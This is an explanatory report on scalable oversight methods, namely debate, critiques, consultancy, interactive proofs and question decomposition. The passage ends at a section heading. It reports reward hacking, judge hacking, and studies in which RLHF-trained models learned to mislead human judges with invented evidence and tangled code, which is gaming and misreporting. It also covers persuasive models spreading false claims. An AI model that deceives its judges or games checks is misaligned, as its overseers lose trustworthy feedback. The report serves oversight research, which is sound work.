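# How humans assisted by AI models can judge hard questions: decomposition, debate and imitative generalization

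## Why some questions are too hard for a human to judge alone

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to give AI systems correct feedback on work that people cannot judge unaided. Developers train these systems partly by having a person or a program score their answers, then making high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the scores are right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judges as quickly becoming the weakest part of this process, because AI systems now produce longer and more complex work than people can assess under time pressure.

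The methods in this report give a judge help from an AI model, called the helper. The judge is the person, or the weaker model standing in for a person, who gives the final verdict. The helper answers the judge's questions, criticises, argues or supplies knowledge. It may be wrong or misleading, so the judge has to get reliable information from an unreliable source.

### How verdicts train a model

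A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text, and it picks up most of its knowledge by doing this over an enormous body of documents. Developers then shape its answers by reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe this stage as a loop: draw responses to a prompt from the model, give each response a number called the reward, and adjust the model's parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more probable. Formally, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

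$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward and $c$ a scaling constant. The last term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage. What counts as a good response enters the formula only through $r$, and developers have three main ways of supplying it.

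In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. The method relies on people recognising good work even when they cannot write a formula for it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most major RLHF papers do not report how much their raters agreed.

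Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human preferences with a model's. This is cheaper, though *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) warns that AI feedback can introduce systematic noise. In a common variant, an AI grader answers yes or no to each weighted criterion in a rubric.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an ordinary program to score answers, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or by running tests on code. It works only on tasks that a program can check, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't one of them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) calls tasks without an adequate automatic signal "fuzzy", with health advice as a recurring example.

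When a judge scores an answer wrongly, the model learns the wrong lesson, because the training procedure receives only the score and not what the judge meant by it. If the judge's errors follow a pattern, answers that fit the pattern earn reward and become more common. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect physics. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a digital claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which the human observer mistook for success. In a more recent case, the judge was a reward model, which OpenAI had built to give its AI a "nerdy" personality. It happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models began mentioning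 them, OpenAI used some of those answers to train further models, and the later models picked up the habit.

This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Automatic checks reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because code can pass the tests without working correctly. Rogero cites an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

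Not every grading error does damage, however. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of AI graders, and measured how often each grader agreed with much stronger reference graders. Closer agreement did not reliably produce a better model. On one set of medical tasks, a model scored 0.46 after training with the grader Grok 4.20 and 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference graders. But training with a very weak grader left the smallest model well below where it had started. The study does not identify which errors do the harm. It may be that scattered errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a model can learn to exploit consistent ones. The reference graders also scored the trained models, so the scores would not have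 revealed mistakes that all the graders shared, which are most likely on questions that nobody judges well.

### Supervision as answering questions

Any act of supervision can be phrased as a question, such as whether a proof is sound, which of two summaries is more accurate, or whether a plan will do harm. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with a question, a set of possible answers and a human who judges between them. This setup also works for a robot that acts step by step, if each action is given its own question. Much of the 2025 research agenda of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rests on the same idea, that people could prevent many kinds of harm by asking an honest system whether a proposed course of action might cause any. Beth Barnes, interviewed by Filan (2021), would also ask the model whether it is being deceptive. All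 of these proposals require some way to tell whether the answers are true.

An answer that a person reaches with help can serve as a decision, as when an engineer consults a model and then approves or rejects a design. It can also serve as a training label, from which a model learns to give such answers directly. Irving and colleagues' debate scheme uses answers as labels, so models argue during training and a later user needs only the answer. Labels make it practical to use judging methods that take a lot of human effort, because people can judge a sample of cases and a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts on the rest. But a consistently wrong label can lead the model to get every similar case wrong, whereas a wrong decision affects only one case.

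### A ladder of questions

How much help the judge needs depends on what people can do with the question unaided. It is useful to arrange questions on a ladder of four steps, from easy to hard:

1. *People can answer the question.* Is there a dog in this photograph? People write down the answers and a model learns to imitate them.
2. *People cannot produce a good answer but recognise one when they see it.* Few guests at a wedding could write a funny speech, and nearly all of them can tell whether they have just heard one. Ordinary RLHF is enough here.
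3. *People cannot recognise a good answer but recognise a good explanation of one.* Where should I go on holiday? In an example from Irving and colleagues, Bali sounds better than Alaska until someone points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and then someone else mentions the two-week express service. The bare answer "Bali" was impossible to judge. With the relevant considerations laid out, the traveller can judge it.
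4. *People can do none of these.* An antiques dealer who has handled thousands of chairs glances at one and calls it a fake, without being able to say why. The customer could check the hunch only by handling the same thousands of chairs.

Most work on scalable oversight is about questions that have a good explanation, where the difficulty is getting that explanation and telling it from a bad one. The dealer's kind of knowledge, which doesn't come with such an explanation, is a separate problem, and language models have a great deal of it. Barnes told Filan that debate works poorly when a model's only reason for a claim is that some rule of thumb worked on all the data it has seen. To check that during a debate, the judge would have to go through the training data again each time.

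How hard a question is to judge depends on who is judging it and how much time they have. Some questions that a radiologist can answer outright would be beyond a patient even with an explanation, and a question is easier for a judge who has a week than for the same judge with five minutes.

### When checking is easier than producing

The step from answering to recognising depends on a familiar asymmetry. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, and anyone can verify the finished grid in a minute. Irving and colleagues compare this to a distinction in computer science. Let $H$ stand for the judge, treated as a fast procedure that returns yes or no. Questions that the judge can settle alone, by computing $H(q)$, correspond to the class P, the problems that a computer can solve quickly. If a model may search for a supporting item $x$, such as the completed grid, the question becomes whether

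$$\exists x.\; H(q,x)$$

holds, and this corresponds to NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The model does the searching, however long that takes, and the judge only has to look at what it found.

The asymmetry fails in several situations. To confirm that an answer $x$ is the *best* one, such as the best holiday destination, the judge would have to compare it with every rival $y$, and the verdict $H(q,x,y)$ would have to be right each time. Similarly, to confirm that a program contains no security holes, the judge would have to rule out every possible hole. In other cases, an answer's merit depends on consequences the judge cannot trace. If AlphaZero, a superhuman board-game program, proposes a move in Go, only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can assess it.

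People may also not know what to look for. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gives the example of a person who asks for a fusion power generator but doesn't understand the requirements well enough to ask the right questions about a design, let alone evaluate it. The commenter thinks human oversight is most likely to fail by producing things designed to look good to supervisors. Training makes all these weaknesses worse because it selects answers for passing the check. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate and is an amateur Go player, compares this to playing too many games against weak opponents and picking up habits that lose to strong ones.

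*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval no longer indicates correctness on such tasks, so training directly on approval is inadequate. According to the paper, developers have two alternatives. They can improve the judgments, which is called scalable oversight, or they can train on easier questions and hope that good behaviour carries over to the hard ones.

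Training a model on questions people can judge, and then relying on what it learned to carry over to questions they can't, necessarily breaks the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed (IID). Cases are IID when the ones a model meets in use come from the same source, in the same way, as the ones it trained on. A test on held-back examples then gives a fair estimate of how the model will do, but without IID the estimate can be badly off. Rogero mentions models that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a chest scan came from, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

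Researchers disagree about how much this matters. By Irving's account, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was already arguing around 2018 that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as the model grew. Irving is more sceptical, and recalls a DeepMind model called Sparrow. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when its developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving partly accepts the objection that Sparrow was weak by present standards and that better models generalise better, but he would not rely on this.

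### Testing oversight by sandwiching

Testing whether an oversight method works requires ground truth, meaning correct answers that the experimenters know independently of the judge. For questions that nobody can judge, no ground truth is available. Plesner and colleagues describe a perfect grader as an unattainable "oracle" and had to use frontier models as a substitute.

Cotra gets around this by picking questions that are too hard for the people in the experiment but not for everyone. In this design, called sandwiching, the model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality results from the model, and the experts then assess how well that group did. For example, people who cannot program might oversee a coding model, or people who speak only French might oversee a model that translates into English.

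Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked out the proposal in detail and ran a small first experiment on it. In their version, the non-experts may use the model however they like but may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. They adjust their approach until they are confident in the results, and the experts check the results only after that. If the non-experts turn out to be wrong, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that gets the right results on the first attempt, before any expert checks them, because no expert will be able to check the results once a model outperforms every expert. Where a dataset already has reliable answers, these can stand in for the experts.

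The sandwiching design has a weakness that is hard to remove. UK AISI points out that tasks some humans can oversee easily may be unusually easy for oversight methods in general, so experiments on them may miss failures that would appear on harder tasks. Success in a sandwiching experiment is evidence about superhuman models only if the non-experts' situation resembles the one that experts will eventually face.

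### Practice in 2026

In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as variations on the same approach. The companies train models to have a good character, use some form of scalable oversight, in which models help to supervise models, and monitor the results closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. So far the evidence comes from models that are below human level in many respects, and experiments with human debaters have already found that some false arguments are too tangled for either side of a debate to find the flaw.

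It is harder to tell how much scalable oversight the companies actually do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Irving believes, without inside knowledge of the period, that the laboratories have for some years trained models against models' own critiques of their work, and that this extends training to fuzzier tasks but breaks down at some point. The two accounts are compatible if Irving counts any use of models to grade models as "scalable oversight".

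## A human with one model: advice, questions and critiques

The simplest way to help a judge is to give them one model to consult before they decide. The model can have one of three roles. In free conversation, it answers whatever the judge asks. In critique, it points out flaws in an existing answer. In consultancy, it argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept that answer.

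### Free conversation

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk freely with a 52-billion-parameter chat model to help them answer two kinds of multiple-choice question. The MMLU questions came largely from practice exams, up to professional level, so most participants lacked the knowledge to answer them. The QuALITY questions were about short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

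The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The table gives the share of correct answers, leaving out one person from each group.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
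| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best run on both tasks. They could not have done this by copying its answers, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

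In their notes, participants describe learning to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the whole question, so that a wrong suggestion would not influence them. They also asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to see whether the model's answers stayed consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up. They noticed that the model tended to accept corrections even when the participant was the one who had misunderstood.

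Help also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The researchers then combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. When the combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Part of this overconfidence probably comes from the combining method, which multiplies the participants' probabilities as if they had answered independently, even though all four had consulted the same model and could have picked up the same mistake.

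The experiment was small and departed from strict sandwiching in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would, although their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves. The results exclude two people who did not count as non-experts because they scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model. Frontier models have since passed the expert estimate on MMLU, so a repeat would need harder questions. The results show that people can get good answers from an unreliable model that is trying to help, but they are weak evidence about a model that is trying to persuade the judge.

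### Written critiques

A critique gives the judge something narrow to check, such as a single faulty line in a program.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They trained models to imitate human-written critiques, then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. One critique, for example, was that a summary set its story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. Labellers who also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore, listed about 50% more flaws.

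A longer list of flaws is better only if the extra flaws are real, so Saunders and colleagues asked some writers to plant a flaw that was hard to spot and record what it was. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help, which means they still missed more than half. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so help led labellers to find more real flaws with little change in the share of invalid critiques.

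The same study compared how well a model can tell whether an answer has a flaw with how well it can describe that flaw to a person. The models were better at detecting flaws than describing them, and larger models showed no clear sign of closing the gap. A judge who relies on critiques may therefore not hear about a flaw that the model can detect.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code instead of summaries. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, so people had to rate its critiques. But a rater who doesn't know whether a program has a bug can't tell a good critique from an invented one. OpenAI's contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded the bugs, and then rated critiques knowing what the bugs were. To keep the bugs hard to find, they tested each one on an existing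 critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least a third of the time.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second person without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison slightly overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the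 critic had flagged.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than human reviewers did. People who worked with it wrote fuller critiques than people working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided people. OpenAI, as quoted by Digital Trends, found that people with CriticGPT's help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. But trainers sometimes mislabeled code after reading about a nonexistent bug, according to OpenAI's list of limitations, reproduced in Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO might be right about coding being dead because of AI*.

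A critic that reports more problems will find more real ones and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run the code. They set the balance by estimating what a comment is worth to the programmer who reads it:

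$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ is what fixing a real bug saves, $V$ is the effort of checking the comment, and $F$ is the damage done by a false alarm. OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. For checks that only supply a training reward, it tolerates more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

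The formula also explains why a critic becomes less useful as the work improves. When few real bugs remain, a given comment is less likely to be correct, and its value can fall below zero. The open-source project storaged (2026) repeatedly ran a model over its code and fixed what the model found. By the last runs, the model was finding almost no real problems, and false alarms and trivial complaints seemed to outnumber them.

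By October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, though an author may act on a mistaken comment, and the figure does not count bugs the reviewer missed. The same underlying model also writes much of the code, so the reviewer may share the code writer's blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

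### Consultancy and persuasion

A model can also act as a consultant, giving the judge reasons to accept an answer rather than to doubt it, as a critic would. Researchers introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for experiments on debate. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

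In some experiments the researchers assign the consultant a side, usually the wrong one half the time. In others the consultant chooses its own side. This choice changes what the judge's score means. Suppose the consultant would pick the right answer to 90% of the questions, and the judge accepts everything it says. The judge then scores 90% if the consultant chooses its side, but 50% if the researchers assign the wrong side half the time. Assigning the side therefore tests whether the judge can resist a false argument, while letting the consultant choose is closer to how people ordinarily use a model.

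An ordinary model may still learn to argue for false answers if developers reward it for winning the judge's approval. When a true answer is hard to find and a false one is easy to defend, this training favours the false one. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect under an ordinary training procedure. They used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, one that chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice, and one that wrote programs. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and the other with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running a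 few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Their approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answers much more often:

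| Task and training reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, imitated verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the question-answering model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented, such as statistics, was more convincing. The programming model began to write tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on writing tests, but the faulty programs often passed all of them.

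Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models were more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. But the study shows that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it to.

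*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are when simply told to persuade. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

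The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further than they did. The models also moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

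The advantage seems to come from volume. A model's typical message was 294 words long and arrived almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

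The experiments mostly used policy questions, which have no answer key, so they do not show that a model can persuade a judge to accept a false answer to a factual question. They do show that people are poor at noticing false claims in a fast conversation. They also suggest that oversight schemes could limit how much a helper may write, though this would also reduce the useful information it provides. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would do little to protect training, because a judge normally gives the verdict straight after the conversation.

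### Asking for evidence that can be checked

A judge does not have to trust the model. The participants who looked up quotations in the QuALITY stories relied on the text instead. Zhang and colleagues turn this kind of checking into a formal procedure based on interactive proofs, an idea from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that are likely to expose a false claim. Here the model is the prover and the person is the verifier.

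In one example, a conference organiser uses a model to produce a schedule, and the output includes a claim that the schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails. If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a $1/J$ chance of exposing it, whatever the model writes.

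Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly. In the example, $q = 1 - 1/J$. People also make mistakes, so let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable risk of approving a false claim, and rejects it if the allotted rounds run out first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its answers to all earlier rounds. Eloquence alone does not increase the evidence, because only passed checks count.

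The number of checks needed depends on how easily an error shows up. Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements, the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, and the acceptable risk is 5%. A schedule with a single conflict then passes a random check with probability $\bar q = 0.991$, so the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. Checking the product of two large matrices takes far fewer. A person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so about five passed checks are enough.

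Extra checks also raise the chance of rejecting a true claim, which can fail any of them if the model answers badly or the person makes a mistake. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least $a$ in each round, a true claim survives $n$ rounds with probability at least $(ac)^n$. A review therefore needs enough rounds to catch false claims but few enough to let true ones through, and for some tasks no number of rounds does both.

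Splitting the work into small checks can still be worthwhile. In one worked example, the aim is to accept a false matrix product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. A person who multiplies the matrices in one go could accept a false product as much as 6.2% of the time. With five small checks and the same total effort, they would accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error. If the single multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

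The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false, and must stay fixed during the review.
- Each check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.
- The limit on human error must hold even when the model presents accurate information in a confusing way, so an average success rate from an experiment is not enough.

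Contested judgments don't meet these conditions, and neither do claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

In the study's experiments, a second model played the verifier instead of a person. It chose its own questions rather than following the procedure, so the results do not test the theorem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted without any revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of cases. This rose to 9.1% when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. However, Sonnet was following a prompt and had not been rewarded in training for fooling Haiku.

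The same pair did badly on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's false initial answers without revision, but only 25.0% of its true ones. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better when questioning GPT-5.5, accepting 36.9% of the false answers and 73.5% of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims, and so challenged only those it partly understood.

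## Splitting a hard question into easier ones

A judge who cannot check a claim as a whole can sometimes check its parts. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller questions whose answers together settle it. A person receives a question, writes sub-questions and hands them to helpers, who may split them further. The person then combines the helpers' answers to answer the original question.

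Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of a person choosing between two designs for a public transport system. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and a helper working on construction could look up comparable projects. Combining the answers takes value judgments as well as facts, such as how much risk to accept for a cheaper system. The person can often do all this without reading the full design documents, because splitting a question about a document takes less knowledge of the document than answering the question.

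### HCH and the factored cognition hypothesis

Paul Christiano describes an idealised version of this procedure in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is recursive like the procedure, since HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano offers it as a precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admits it has many problems.

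One difficulty, which a commenter on the post pointed out, is that the definition refers to itself, so many different machines may satisfy it, including some strange ones. For example, if Hugh always passed his question on unchanged and repeated whatever came back, any answer would fit the definition. Limiting the number of levels removes this difficulty, because the copies at the bottom have to answer alone. In practice, a model would stand in for the copies, and developers could train it on the combined answers, which is the idea behind iterated amplification.

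HCH gives good answers only if hard thinking can be divided into small pieces. The factored cognition hypothesis is that it can, and that enough short, separate steps can match one person's long thought. Each step has to be self-contained, so that someone can do it without knowing the larger task. Ordinary teamwork is less strict, since everyone who helps design an electric car knows they are designing a car. Safety researchers like short steps because people can check them one at a time, and because it is far easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years.

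### A tree of 1,093 questions

Suppose a 700-page report concludes that new bus lanes reduced a city's road deaths, and an official has to decide whether the report supports that conclusion. The official asks three sub-questions: whether deaths really fell, whether the lanes caused the fall, and whether the report deals with the evidence against it. Each helper asks three more, and this continues until there are six levels below the original question. One path from top to bottom might look like this:

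1. Does the report support its conclusion?
2. Does it show that the bus lanes caused the fall in deaths?
3. Does it rule out other causes?
4. Does it rule out lower speed limits?
5. Did speed limits stay the same on the streets with new lanes?
6. Did they stay the same on those streets in the northern district?
7. Does the table on page 212 give Mill Road the same limit in both years?

The whole tree contains

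$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1{,}093$$

questions. The 729 at the bottom are the leaves, which helpers answer directly from the report. With one page per leaf, the tree can cover all 700 pages, although no helper reads more than a page or a few short answers. At ten minutes per question the work adds up to about 182 hours. A judge with less time could follow a single path of seven questions, as in some forms of debate.

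The verdict can be wrong even if every answer in the tree is right, because the tree may leave out a question that matters. For example, if the helper who lists other possible causes doesn't think of speed limits, nobody will look at page 212.

### How errors add up

If the verdict is right only when all 1,093 answers are right, and each answer is independently right with probability $p$, then the verdict is right with probability $p^{1093}$. That is about 0.002% if helpers are 99% accurate, and about 90% if they are 99.99% accurate.

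Few real trees are this fragile. A person combining three answers may notice that one is implausible, and a conclusion that rests on several independent pieces of evidence can still hold if one of them is wrong. But a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, comes close to the worst case.

Redundancy helps a great deal. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put each question to a model repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has a single wrong rival, the chance of getting all $s$ questions right is

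$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For the bus-lane tree with 99% accurate helpers, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of a right verdict from 0.002% to about 89%. Requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9% and takes roughly 3,300 answers instead of 1,093. Larger trees need few extra answers per question, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

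Voting works only if the copies' mistakes are independent. If every copy of the model gives the same wrong answer to 1% of the questions, about 11 answers in the tree will be wrong however many copies vote. Copies of one model have the same training, so some shared mistakes are likely.

A cross-check can catch a shared mistake by using a different question whose answer would conflict with the wrong one. For instance, a helper could add up the deaths street by street and compare the sum with the city's total. Christiano and colleagues built similar checks into a program that splits up the problem of finding the distance between two points in a network. The program requests the first stop on the route, tests whether that stop is next to the starting point, and reports a failure if it isn't.

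Uncertain answers are harder to combine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing methods cannot combine sub-answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another. Two helpers may each report an 80% chance that the bus lanes saved lives, but if both relied on the same police database, the second report adds little to the first. The person combining them would have to know about the shared source, which a short answer may not mention.

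### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research non-profit, tested whether people can judge an argument when none of them sees all of it. Its experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used film reviews from Roger Ebert's site. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw just one step, such as a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. In this method, called factored evaluation, Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

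The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When they judged arguments with two layers of support, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs for this result after seeing the data. With a cut-off of 50% and a less strict way of pooling the judges' estimates, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Two layers were not clearly better than one, so the experiment gives no evidence that deeper trees work better.

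Every step must pass, so a false claim has to get past all the judges. But one mistaken judgment is enough to reject a true claim, and that risk grows with the number of steps. The judges also found individual steps hard, disagreeing widely about the same step and often failing to notice missing evidence. One argument was meant to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world, but its evidence showed only that the reviewer was glad the film had spread. The judges overlooked the difference, and the second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

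This was a test of oversight, since the judges had not read the reviews and the experimenters knew which claims were true. An earlier Ought project tested capability, meaning whether people can solve problems in pieces at all. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems in the autumn of 2018. Each had ten minutes on a problem before handing their notes and code to someone new. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 hours of work, the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

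The longest chain had 41 people and probably failed because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same person made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players were new to this way of working and spread thinly across the problems, and they worked in a chain instead of a tree. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

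### Summarising books that the judges have not read

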